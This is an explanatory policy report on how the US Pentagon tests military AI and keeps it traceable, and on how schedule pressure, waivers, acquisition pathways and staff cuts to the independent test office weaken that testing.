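# Testing and traceability requirements for military AI fielded under schedule pressure

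## Background: how military AI is tested and what traceability means

Test and evaluation (T&E) of military AI means measuring what a system does and judging from the results whether it is fit for its intended use. Traceability is the ability to follow an output back to the data, model, settings and human decisions that produced it. Armed forces want both for any complex equipment, but they are harder to achieve with AI, especially when a deadline leaves little time between finishing a model and using it.

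Suppose a headquarters receives software that marks possible targets in drone video, several months before its planned release. Some weeks later, a strike hits the wrong building. Investigators then have to establish which version of the model was running and with which settings, what data it received, and who decided to act on its output. They will be unable to answer some of these questions if the developers have since replaced the model twice, or nobody kept the video, or nobody recorded what the operator's screen showed. They will also have to turn to the test programme to find out whether anyone had tried the software on similar buildings, with operators as busy as those on shift that night.

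Most public documents on the testing and traceability of military AI come from the US Department of Defense, or the Pentagon. The department also uses the name Department of War, a secondary designation under an executive order (Congressional Research Service, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2026).

### Kinds of military AI

The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI across the department as of February 2026, according to officials of its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which is responsible for AI adoption and policy. They gave the figure for *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Four kinds of AI matter most for targeting and weapons, and they need different tests.

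Target-recognition models label objects in images. For example, a model might draw a box around part of a drone's video frame and label it a truck, with a confidence score. Testers can compare these labels with those of human experts and count the misses and false alarms.

Decision-support software arranges information for someone who has to act on it. The best-known example is Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 as its flagship AI project. Maven includes target recognition, which detects and identifies objects in imagery and video. GAO describes its purpose as helping commands locate objects and direct analysts to unusual activity in near real time. Maven's value depends on what the analyst does next, so a test that scores only the labels doesn't assess how analysts use them.

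General-purpose language models, the technology behind chatbots, produce text in response to text. On a military network, a model might summarise a day's intelligence reports for a staff officer. Scoring these models is difficult because users can make almost any request, and many requests have no single right answer. The Department of Defense's manual for the operational testing of AI, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature. GAO nonetheless found agentic AI, which carries out a series of steps by itself, among the uses it examined.

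The manual defines an autonomous system as one with authority to make decisions without human intervention. A loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then dives on a target, counts as autonomous if its software picks the target. In that case, the human decision comes at launch, and a useful record has to include what the operator knew at that moment. A separate Pentagon directive, 3000.09, sets requirements for human oversight and operational testing of certain autonomous systems.

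### Developmental, operational and live-fire testing

The Pentagon's testing sequence evolved around aircraft, missiles and vehicles. Developmental testing comes first, while engineers are still building the system, to find faults and check the system against its specification and contract. Contractors do part of this testing, and government organisations such as the Air Force Test Center do the rest. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees it for selected programmes.

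Operational testing checks whether a system works in its mission. The statute, as reproduced in the legal database CounselStack, defines it as "the field test, under realistic combat conditions", of a weapon or a key component of one. Testers judge effectiveness, which is whether a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions, and suitability, which is whether the unit can keep the system in satisfactory use. Suitability includes reliability, safety, training and interface design. Each military department has an operational test agency that runs these tests and reports to the head of its service. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the agency must use trained operators and equipment representative of what units will receive. The contractor's employees may take part only as far as they would help to run or maintain the system in real operations.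 Any further help from them would hide operator confusion that the test is meant to find.

Operational tests vary in scope. An early operational assessment may rely on documents and early data, and a later operational assessment may use a system that is not yet final. Initial operational test and evaluation is the full examination before mass production or full deployment. Follow-on tests cover later modifications, new threats and loss of performance in service. Rapid prototyping programmes hold an operational demonstration instead.

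The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes developmental and operational testing as distinct phases in traditional Air Force practice. A system that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing, and one that passes is cleared for fielding.

Live-fire testing examines a system's survivability and lethality. Testers attack the system in its combat configuration with real or substitute threats, and fire its own weapons at realistic targets. The programme manager names the organisations that run the tests. They start with components, early enough to correct the design, and work up to testing the complete, combat-loaded system unless the Secretary of Defense formally waives that requirement. The threats include cyberattack and electromagnetic attack as well as munitions, so live-fire testing covers software too.

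Programme managers answer for cost, schedule and performance, and a bad test result can damage all three. Because of this conflict of interest, Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983. The Director's office oversees operational and live-fire testing across the Pentagon. *Independent Weapons Testing Comes Under Fire, Again*, from the watchdog group POGO, says the aim was to protect operational testing from the influence of the procurement bureaucracy, and the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* describes vehement objections at the time. Both groups advocate for the office, but the statute supports their account of its purpose. An older version, reproduced in OpenJurist's *10 USC 139*, makes the Director independent of every official responsible for acquisition and allows the Director to take views straight to the Secretary without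 anyone's approval. The Director may advise on developmental testing but may not be responsible for it, which keeps the office from later judging work it directed.

DOT&E publishes a list of the programmes it oversees, approves their operational and live-fire test plans, observes the tests and independently analyses the data. It sends its reports to the Secretary and to Congress. It also has some power to delay programmes, since a major defence programme may not move beyond low-rate initial production until DOT&E has delivered its report on the initial operational test. This check suits tanks better than software, because a command can copy a finished model to all its workstations in an afternoon, with no low-rate stage at which to pause. Scanlon (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that the Pentagon has also cut its test-oversight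 workforce.

### The acquisition pathways

A programme's acquisition pathway, the set of Pentagon rules under which it buys the system, determines which tests it faces and when. *Selecting and Transitioning Pathways*, a guide from the Defense Acquisition University, describes the purposes and time limits of the six pathways. The 2024 Department of Defense instruction sets out their testing requirements.

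- Urgent capability acquisition serves urgent operational needs in less than two years, and part of the testing may follow deployment.
- The middle tier of acquisition allows up to five years to field a prototype or to buy proven technology in quantity, with an operational demonstration as its characteristic test.
- Major capability acquisition is the structured route for large, lasting military systems, and requires an initial operational test before full-rate production.
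- The software acquisition pathway requires a first working release within a year after the Pentagon commits funds and new capability at least once a year after that, with operational testers following the development work as it goes on.
- The defense business systems pathway covers software for finance, logistics, personnel and similar functions, with an operational assessment before limited deployment and an initial operational test before full deployment.
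- The acquisition of services pathway covers bought-in work such as research, logistics or transport, and requires operational testing only where the service affects the performance of fighting units.

Programmes can combine pathways or move from one to another. Weapon programmes can follow the first four (GAO, *DOD Acquisition Reform*, 2024). In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth narrowed the choice for software by directing the department's components to use the software pathway (Albon, *Hegseth mandates streamlined software acquisition approach in new memo*, 2025). On 8 April 2026 the Pentagon amended the instruction that governs all the pathways (DAU, *Policies and Guides Change Log*), so anyone planning a test programme should check the programme's duties against the amended text.

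The National Academies committee knew of only a few examples of AI in major Air Force programmes, including Project Maven. In those cases, the AI was added to a system that had already been fielded, outside the usual acquisition process. AI added this way can miss tests that the ordinary rules would have required.

### Why machine learning strains the sequence

In the traditional sequence, engineers specify a design, testers find its faults, and engineers correct them, on the assumption that the result will stay much the same for years. The National Academies committee concluded that the Air Force's long-standing processes, which sharply separate developmental from operational testing, fail when applied to AI. Its evidence on Air Force practice came in part from presentations by the service's test leaders in or before 2023, and the Pentagon has since issued guidance specific to AI. The technical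 difficulties remain, however, and come from how machine-learning systems work.

In conventional software, a programmer writes the decision rules. A tester who finds a wrong result can trace it to a line of code and then to the requirement behind that line. A machine-learning model derives its rules from patterns in its training data and stores them as many numerical parameters that nobody wrote. The dataset is therefore part of the design. If it contains few images of trucks under snow, that gap is a design fault that inspecting the code would not reveal.

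Training also involves chance. The Department of Defense warns in its AI test manual that the same training data can produce different models on different runs. Test results therefore apply only to the model tested, and a retrained version needs new evidence even if its developers changed nothing on purpose.

It is even harder to predict how a model will behave in new conditions. Engineers can't test an aircraft at every speed and altitude, but they understand flight well enough to estimate how it will behave between tested points and slightly beyond them. The Office of Developmental Test, Evaluation and Assessment's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* points out that machine learning has no underlying theory to support such estimates. Small changes in the input can also produce chaotic changes in the output, so a model that reads one image correctly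 may misread another that looks almost the same to the human eye. The National Academies committee treated it as certain that deployed models will meet conditions missing from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. Its example was a mislabelled object informing a targeting decision.

Developers retrain models to handle new conditions, which leads to frequent updates. Makers of self-driving cars refine their models with data from cars on the road, sometimes selecting moments when the software and the driver disagree. The committee wanted military platforms to capture comparable data, but it noted that commercial tools are usually designed for a constant, fast connection to a data centre. Forward units often lack one and may have to retrain and retest in the field. Two units could then be running different models under the same product name, and an investigator who examined the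 headquarters copy would have the wrong model.

The Pentagon now accepts that testing has to continue after fielding, and its 2024 instruction calls for "more dynamic" follow-on testing of AI-enabled systems. There is no formally approved policy for developmental testing of these systems, so the responsible office refers programmes to a guidebook from February 2025.

### Traceability and its three parts

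In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, after 15 months of work by an advisory body, the Defense Innovation Board. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, the "responsible" principle requires personnel to use judgment and remain responsible for the AI they build and use. The "equitable" principle requires them to take deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias, and the "traceable" principle requires them to understand the technology and how it was developed. To be "reliable", each capability must have defined uses and pass tests within those uses throughout its life. To be "governable", a system must allow people to disengage it or switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. The January 2026 AI strategy puts speed first, but GAO still described the principles in October 2026 as the basis of the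 department's approach to responsible AI.

The "traceable" principle requires that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation, including through "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources and design procedures and documentation". This wording covers how a system was developed better than what happened during a particular use. It does not mention a log of individual outputs or of the people who acted on them. Investigators need that information too, so for their purposes traceability requires records of how the system was developed, what it produced, and who acted on its outputs.

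Data traceability covers the examples used to train and test the model and the inputs it received in use. Data lineage is the record of where data came from and what people did to it. Configuration traceability identifies the exact model, software, hardware and settings at a given moment, and a configuration baseline is an approved record of all of them. Decision traceability covers what the system produced, what the operator saw and what the operator did. It also covers earlier decisions, such as who approved the system for use with a known weakness and who waived a test.

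In the case of the wrong building, each missing part of the record leaves investigators unable to answer a different question. Without the input data, they cannot tell whether the model was poor or was a good model working from an out-of-date image. Without the configuration, they cannot run the same model again. Without the decisions, they cannot tell whether the operator accepted a false label or overruled a correct one.

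Traceability also differs from explainability, the degree to which people can understand why a model reached its result. The Department of Defense's AI test manual lists "traceable" among the ethical principles that testers evaluate, and lists interpretability separately, alongside safety and security. A good record might show that a specific version of a model received a specific video frame at 02:14 and labelled a building as a weapons store, and that the operator approved the label nine seconds later. It would not show why the model produced that label. Investigators who have the same model, settings and frame can rerun the case, alter parts of the image and see what changes the result, which may partly explain it.

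## How schedule pressure removes tests

A programme can lose a test in several ways. The deadline may leave too little time to finish it, or an official may waive the requirement. The programme may follow an acquisition pathway that never required the test. There may be too few testers, or they may know too little about the system. A commander may also accept the system on the promise of a later test that nobody runs. A waiver should leave a signed document. The other losses show up in the programme's documents as inconsistent dates, weaker tests with similar names, and missing results.

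### The orders that set the pace

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the department's AI strategy as a memorandum on 9 January (Department of War, 2026). Its premise is that military AI is a race and that "speed wins". Hegseth told senior leaders that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment".

The strategy orders CDAO to agree a delivery schedule with AI vendors so that the department can deploy the newest frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models on the market, "within 30 days of public release". It also makes this speed a primary criterion for buying them. The department must be able to deploy a new model within that time, but the order does not require every unit to switch to every new model. Military testers may not have seen a model's final version before its public release, when the 30 days begin.

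The strategy also creates a Barrier Removal Board under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Board meets monthly, can waive requirements not set by statute, and can escalate other obstacles for immediate resolution. Hegseth listed T&E and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, alongside data sharing, contracting, hiring and authorisations to operate (the security approvals software needs before it can run on a government network). In a speech at SpaceX's headquarters that month, he said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

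Hegseth also changed what the department measures. CDAO must report monthly on deployment speed and cycle time for seven "pace-setting projects", which include AI agents for battle management and GenAI.mil, a portal that gives staff access to commercial models. It must also rank a wider group of AI projects by speed and impact. Later funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and on its effect on the mission. CDAO could define mission effect in a way that includes accuracy, but the strategy has no separate measure of tests completed or errors found in the field. A programme manager who spends an extra month on testing will therefore have to report a longer cycle time, and may get no credit for the testing.

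President Trump issued a second order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June 2026. It replaces a Biden administration memorandum and covers the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. It directs them to give their staff broad access to the most advanced frontier models "without delay". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing adoption.

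That is a fair description of the emphasis, but NSPM-11 also requires "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing, for AI across the national security agencies. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons. The Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods for review by presidential advisers. A planned AI test range depends on money from Congress.

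Agencies had the same 120 days to revise their procurement processes for "rapid onboarding" of new models. The test methods still had to pass review before publication, so agencies could start buying faster before they agreed on how to test what they bought. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) also objects that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and directs no funding to it. NSPM-11 specifies who must write the test methods, but not who must apply them to each new model.

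Kane and Chaudhry attribute a one-month deployment mandate to NSPM-11 as well, but its text contains no such rule. A programme that cites a 30-day deadline as its reason for a short test is relying on the January strategy.

### When the deadline is shorter than the test

Suppose a headquarters wants a new language model to summarise intelligence reports. Testers need a week to install it on a classified network, two weeks to compare its summaries with analysts' summaries, two weeks to run trials with duty officers, and a week to study the results. That is six weeks of work, but the deadline is 30 days away. Some of the work can overlap, but the officers can't start until the model runs on their network. Their trial comes near the end, so any earlier delay shortens it first. The team may end up with scores for the summaries but almost no evidence of how officers use the summaries.

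If time is shorter still, the team may have only the vendor's scores. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the department already relies on vendor-provided benchmarks, which leaves companies assessing their own products. Even if a vendor reports its scores honestly, its benchmark may use documents, questions and users unlike those in the headquarters.

The department has moved more slowly than its 30-day target. Hegseth said in January that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, would go live on GenAI.mil "later this month". It arrived on 31 August, together with ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT's approval for unclassified work followed "months of security testing" (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). However, a long wait does not prove that anyone tested a model for the mission. Security testers check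 whether software endangers the network and its data, and a model can pass their checks while writing poor summaries.

The pace-setting projects are also behind schedule. The strategy required a first demonstration with users within six months, by early July. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed this deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status. Late demonstrations may give testers more time, but only if the fielding dates are also pushed back. Otherwise, the delay leaves less time for the remaining tests.

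If a vendor replaces its model every few months and a full test takes just as long, the test report will describe a model that users no longer have. Kane and Chaudhry say this already happens in security reviews, where the reviewed version is often obsolete before the paperwork is approved.

The simplest way to find this kind of loss is to compare the programme's dates. The fielding date may have been set before the test plan was written, which suggests that someone fitted the plan to the time available. The test report may be dated after the release it was supposed to inform. The plan may call for 400 trial runs and the report describe 150, with no explanation of which ones the team dropped. Reviewers can also compare the version numbers in the report and the release notice, and check whether the government or the vendor produced the results.

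### Waivers

The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive requirements set by statute, such as the DOT&E report due before a major defence programme enters full production. But the Pentagon's AI test manual, its instruction on operational testing and Directive 3000.09 are departmental policy, and the Board appears to have the authority to waive any of their requirements that no statute repeats. These could include much of the testing designed specifically for AI.

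The AI test manual leaves out generative AI for now, so a programme may have few testing requirements to waive for a language model. It could skip a detailed test of the model without breaking the manual's rules.

The Board's place in the organisation also creates a conflict of interest, because one official is responsible for fielding AI quickly, for part of its testing, and for the Board, which can excuse programmes from tests. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees some developmental testing and, according to GAO's October 2026 review, has supervised CDAO since August 2025. The January strategy added the Board to those responsibilities.

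NSPM-11 shows how the government can limit a waiver. The memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but lets agency heads grant exceptions. Each exception lasts no longer than a year, and the agency head must report it in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days. The January strategy contains no comparable terms for the Barrier Removal Board. It does not require the Board to set an expiry date for a waiver, give a reason for it or inform the people who will use the system. The Board may do all of this anyway, but a programme office can't assume that it will.

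A useful waiver records the requirement, the system version, the person who approved the exception, the reason and the remaining risk. If it excuses a programme from "testing requirements" in general, nobody can tell later which checks were missing. An open-ended waiver is also a warning sign, because the exemption may outlast the emergency. A waiver dated after the release is another, since it suggests that someone approved the omission only after it had happened. Sometimes there is no waiver, and a project officer has written "not applicable" beside a test. If the requirement did apply, that entry has the effect of a waiver, possibly from someone with no authority to grant one.

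### Pathways with lighter duties

A programme needs no waiver to skip a test that its acquisition pathway never required. The middle tier of acquisition, for example, usually calls for an operational demonstration instead of a full initial operational test. This can be sensible for a service buying more of a radio it already uses, since it has less to learn from a full test than a service buying its first autonomous weapon.

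By February 2026, DOT&E's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts, Scanlon reported in Military Times (2026), citing a GAO audit. Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this oversight. The services' own test agencies may still test the other efforts, but DOT&E does not approve those test plans or independently analyse the data. The figures cover weapons of every kind, so they do not show how many AI systems lack DOT&E oversight.

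DOT&E's action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO they were concerned that the military departments could use the middle tier to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. Their concern is not proof that any department has done so. The opportunity exists partly because the law doesn't explicitly place middle-tier programmes under DOT&E's oversight, a gap that GAO raised for Congress to consider.

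Oversight can also change while equipment without AI is being rapidly fielded. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* describes Army units receiving limited numbers of the XM7 rifle under rapid-fielding authorities while the Army was still reviewing broader adoption. At the same time, DOT&E was restructuring the list of programmes it oversees.

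A separate GAO report from December 2025 found weaknesses in the Pentagon's test policies. The policies for the major capability and middle-tier pathways largely lacked good practices such as involving testers early enough to influence the design and reserve people and test ranges, according to a summary of the report in an August 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). GAO made 13 recommendations, of which the Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The members of the House and Senate armed services committees who signed the letter said the Pentagon had not yet addressed any of the recommendations.

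A reviewer can look for the document that records the decision to put the programme on its pathway. It should explain why the pathway suits the technology. Its date also matters, because if the programme changed pathways shortly before a demanding test, the reason deserves close attention. Titles can also mislead, since a reader who doesn't know the rules may mistake an "operational demonstration" for an "operational test". The papers may describe an AI model as a small upgrade to equipment already in service, in which case the reviewer should check whether anyone retested the equipment with the model in it.

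### Testers without time or expertise

Sometimes a test requirement stays in place but the staff who would enforce it are cut. On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered a large cut to DOT&E. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) limited the office to 30 civilian posts and 15 military personnel, with at most one member of the senior civil service. It also ended the office's contractor support within seven days. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

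GAO audited the order's effects between January and June 2026 for its report *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). It examined DOT&E's staffing data from before and after the order and judged the data reliable enough for the purpose. It interviewed officials from DOT&E, the Deputy Secretary's office and the Pentagon's administrative service. It also reviewed documents from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that supplies DOT&E with analysts and manages its test data. The table gives the authorised civilian posts.

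| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The starting total of 89 conflicts with other accounts of the same audit. Military Times and the lawmakers' letter both say the order cut authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) adds that 106 of the 126 posts were filled, which is still more than 89, so vacancies can't explain the difference. At the time of the order, a defence official put the total at 94 staff, including military personnel, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg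 of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

GAO's table may leave out some posts from units that the reorganisation abolished. For instance, it has no row for the former directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Such omissions could explain the gap of 37 posts, but it remains unresolved. The office lost about 66% of its posts if it started with 89, and 76% if it started with 126. It recovered to only 45, and most of the restored posts went to space and cyber. Land warfare regained one of the 15 posts it had lost.

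At the same time, DOT&E's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173 in fiscal 2025, after holding between 237 and 266 in fiscal years 2021 to 2024. Staff cuts do not account for every removal, because some programmes had finished testing and others had ended or merged. DOT&E also removed some programmes because it decided they no longer needed its oversight. These removals matter most to a reviewer because only these programmes were still running and might have had more tests to come.

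The list of programmes shrank, but not enough to offset the loss of staff. Excluding the front office, GAO's table shows 72 posts before the cut, or one for every 3.7 programmes on the fiscal 2024 list, and 38 posts in January 2026, or one for every 4.6 programmes on the fiscal 2025 list. The comparison is rough because some of those posts are not for action officers and the dates don't match exactly. Starting from 126 posts would probably make the increase in programmes per post look larger.

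Action officers told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on the Institute for Defense Analyses contract, and reductions in secure workspace made classified programmes harder to oversee. Military Times reported gaps in electronic warfare expertise. An officer without that background can check that a jamming test took place, but may not notice that the jamming was too weak to resemble an enemy's.

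The loss of senior posts may also have made objections to weak test plans easier to ignore when a programme is under pressure, though this effect is less visible. The old deputy directors ranked roughly with two-star generals, which helped them in disputes with the services. Their replacements could still object, but they were more junior action officers who took on the deputy role as a second job.

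GAO concluded that DOT&E's capacity had fallen and that the risk of undocumented shortcomings in fielded weapons had grown. It did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a serious fault because of the cuts, but this is only mildly reassuring, since fewer people are now looking for such faults. Much of the evidence about the consequences comes from DOT&E staff, who know the work well but have an interest in a larger office, though their account fits the staffing figures.

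DOT&E's work has also become harder to check from outside. According to the lawmakers' letter, the department had removed all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July 2026. DOT&E had also missed a 60-day deadline to tell Congress how the reorganisation was affecting its work, and in June it was still analysing its workload.

An overstretched test office can still sign every required document, so a reviewer should look at what its officials did before signing. An officer who approved plans for a missile, a radar and a target-recognition model within a few days may have had little time to examine any of them. Other signs of an overstretched office are a plan that passed without comment, a test that no independent official attended, and an assessment that repeats the contractor's analysis without using the raw data.

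### Requirements that nobody wrote

Testers judge a system against its requirements, so a missing requirement can weaken a test before anyone schedules it. For example, if a contract never states how often a model may miss a vehicle, testers can report the number of misses but can't say that the model failed.

The Pentagon's Responsible AI programme was supposed to help prevent this by turning the department's ethical principles into tools, processes and requirements. GAO reviewed the programme between September 2024 and October 2026. A 2022 plan had set out 64 lines of effort, and CDAO's records showed that 29 of them (45%) were still incomplete in April 2026. The count isn't weighted by the size of each task, so it doesn't mean that 45% of the work remained.

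The division in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and CDAO officials told GAO that it was unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the division had begun to build clearer testing processes that spring and then lost staff to a resignation scheme and a return-to-office order. The department's main forum for Responsible AI held no meetings from late 2024 until August 2025, which officials attributed to competing work such as a toolkit for generative AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), citing GAO's review, reports that during the gap officials in four components had problems that collaboration could have helped with.

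GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, Navy, Air Force, Cyber Command and Special Operations Command, about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the results. Four respondents said no requirements for their system matched the department's Responsible AI tenets, the six areas that the programme is meant to cover. Four said their offices had not identified operational risks. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know.

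All ten respondents had taken at least one step towards governing their system, and nine had set up an oversight body or begun to do so. Some of the obstacles they reported were practical. The Marine Corps respondent said that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, and the Air Force respondent said that suppliers disclosed too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models. A programme that meets either obstacle close to its deadline may not have time to find another way to check the system.

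Ten cases can show that these gaps exist, but not how common they are. GAO did not design the sample to represent the department's 378 reported AI uses, a count that officials thought was probably too low, so the 40% figure for AI without suitable requirements can't be applied to the Pentagon as a whole. The responsible offices also supplied the answers themselves, and someone who doesn't know about monitoring may be unaware of an existing plan. The survey can't show the effects of the January strategy because it ran from June to August 2025, before Hegseth issued the strategy.

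This gap appears in a programme's papers as a test plan that lists activities without pass marks. The plan may include "assess reliability" or "evaluate operator trust" without specifying what result would delay the release. The risk register may cover cost and delivery but omit model errors. If pass marks exist, their date matters, because a team that writes them after seeing the results can choose ones the system already meets.

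### Tests promised for after fielding

A commander facing an urgent threat may reasonably accept a system before testing is complete. The urgent capability pathway allows this, and some faults appear only in real use. But once the system is in service, support for finishing the tests may fade. Developers move on to the next version, operators come to depend on the current one, and a bad result would mean withdrawing a system people use every day.

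Outsiders have trouble documenting dropped tests, because a test that nobody ran produces no report. GAO's survey gives an indirect indication. Three of the ten respondents could not say whether monitoring would continue after deployment, although monitoring is often cheaper and easier to arrange than a new field trial. Their uncertainty suggests that some offices had not assigned monitoring to a particular person, or had not told those running the system who that person was, though it doesn't prove that anyone broke a promise.

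A credible promise to test later has an owner, a date, a budget and a stated consequence if the system fails. Vague conditions such as "subject to follow-on testing" have none of these. Reviewers can check later meeting records to see whether the test keeps being postponed. They can also check whether anyone booked a range, operators or computing time. If a report eventually appears, it may cover a newer version, leaving the one that units used in the meantime untested.

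### The argument over speed

Hegseth bases his case on the harm that delay can do. In a November 2025 speech quoted by Military Times, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the chance that the department buys something that performs badly or wastes money, and operational risk is the chance that troops go into combat without something they need. Hegseth similarly said the DOT&E cut would help troops "get what they need faster", according to DefenseScoop.

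While a new system is being tested, units keep using the old one, which may be slow, inaccurate or dangerous. If a target-recognition model would halve the number of vehicles that analysts miss, a six-month test means six more months at the higher miss rate. Commercial models also improve quickly, so a long approval process can leave troops with software that civilians have already replaced. NSPM-11 says that rivals are deploying their own systems with little regard for human oversight. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, said in GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, "Speed defines victory in the AI era".

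The strategy also calls for "continuous field experimentation", in which operators receive a system early and developers collect their comments within days. This can work well for software that drafts routine letters, because a user can spot a bad draft and discard it. It is much riskier for a weapon, where the first serious error may kill someone. The approach also requires operators to notice mistakes, and an analyst who never learns that a building was misidentified can't report the error.

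Kane and Chaudhry criticise the lack of testing that followed the removal of old barriers, but they call many of the removals long overdue. This is a notable concession because Chaudhry works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and would be inclined to favour safeguards. They report that a single security authorisation can take 12 to 18 months. In a mid-2026 survey of department decision-makers, nobody reported a time below six months. Offices are supposed to be able to accept each other's approvals, but they often repeat the whole review.

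Their remedy is to speed up security approval while keeping a separate, independent test of whether the system does its job. The Barrier Removal Board's wide remit makes that separation easy to lose, since the strategy lists authorisations and T&E together as blockers. A duplicate security review may add months without producing new information, whereas a first trial with operators may take just as long but show that they can't use the system.

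The argument from delay also depends on the new system being better than the old one, which someone has to measure. Kane and Chaudhry cite Army evaluations from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven may have improved a great deal since then, and its speed may justify some loss of accuracy. But without a newer comparison, commanders can't tell how much accuracy they give up for the extra speed.

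Schmidt and Guertin, the last two people to lead DOT&E before the cut, give the strongest defence of independent testing in *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (2025). They accept that the old acquisition process is too slow and that testing has to change, but warn that a good demonstration or a contractor's report can create false confidence by hiding a weakness that would emerge under realistic conditions. For example, a drone might be unable to connect through a particular network in particular conditions. If nobody has tested that combination, the failure could stop sensors from passing targets to weapons in the middle of a mission.

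Schmidt and Guertin also argue that less testing can slow adoption. Commanders hesitate to use equipment whose limits they don't know, and they can learn from a clear test report when to rely on it. Schmidt and Guertin call this the "speed of trust". GAO describes a similar aim for Responsible AI, which the department created partly to overcome hesitancy and speed adoption. Schmidt and Guertin's argument is plausible, but they give no figures comparing how quickly units adopt well-tested and poorly tested systems. They also acknowledge the opposite danger, that people will trust an AI system too much. In that case a lack of testing would not slow adoption, and the unit would keep using the system with its faults undiscovered.

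As former directors, Schmidt and Guertin are obviously attached to the office. But Hegseth's side has published little evidence on the central question of how much independent testing delays programmes. The order that cut DOT&E refers to an internal review and a financial saving, but names no programme that the office had delayed. In their letter, the lawmakers asked for the studies behind both the cut and the claimed saving.

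Schmidt and Guertin agree with Hegseth on more than the two sides' language suggests. They want frequent small updates, automated tests and trials in front-line units, all of which would fit the January strategy. They disagree with him about the order of the changes. They argue that automated testing tools are still immature and need validation by experienced people. If a department dismisses its testers first, it may have nobody left who can tell whether the tools work.

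## What a test plan must contain

A programme that is short of time can see what it is giving up only if it has a complete test plan to cut from. The main source for such a plan is the Department of Defense's AI test manual, DoD Manual 5000.101, which took effect on 9 December 2024. It covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems on every acquisition pathway, and systems bought outside the pathways, such as missile defence. The manual groups its requirements by document and by office, but a tester writing a plan would take them in a different order, from the system's purpose to how to monitor it in service.

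The manual falls under DoD Instruction 5000.98, the Department of Defense's general rules for operational and live-fire testing. The instruction requires test planning to start alongside the acquisition strategy, while the programme can still change its requirements and contracts. Planners must also allow time and resources to correct faults and verify the corrections before the next test or decision. If the schedule leaves no time between the last test and the release date, a team that finds a serious fault must either miss the deadline or field the system with the fault.

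### Intended use and operating conditions

The manual calls for a detailed understanding of what the system, including its human operator, should do, how it should do it, and what might prevent it. "Detect vehicles in drone video" is too vague to test. A better version might be "mark military trucks for an analyst to review, in daylight video from this camera, at altitudes between 1,000 and 3,000 metres". This wording makes it clear that night video is outside the intended use, and that the programme must either test the system on night video or tell units not to rely on it for that.

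The plan must also describe the test conditions. The instruction requires testers to cover natural and man-made environments, including extreme ones, and the threats they expect during the system's life. Scenarios must be based on how units plan to fight. The test must also include the equipment and forces the system works with, some of which may belong to partner nations. For the truck detector, this could mean snow, smoke, camouflage nets, a jammed video link, and allied trucks that resemble the enemy's.

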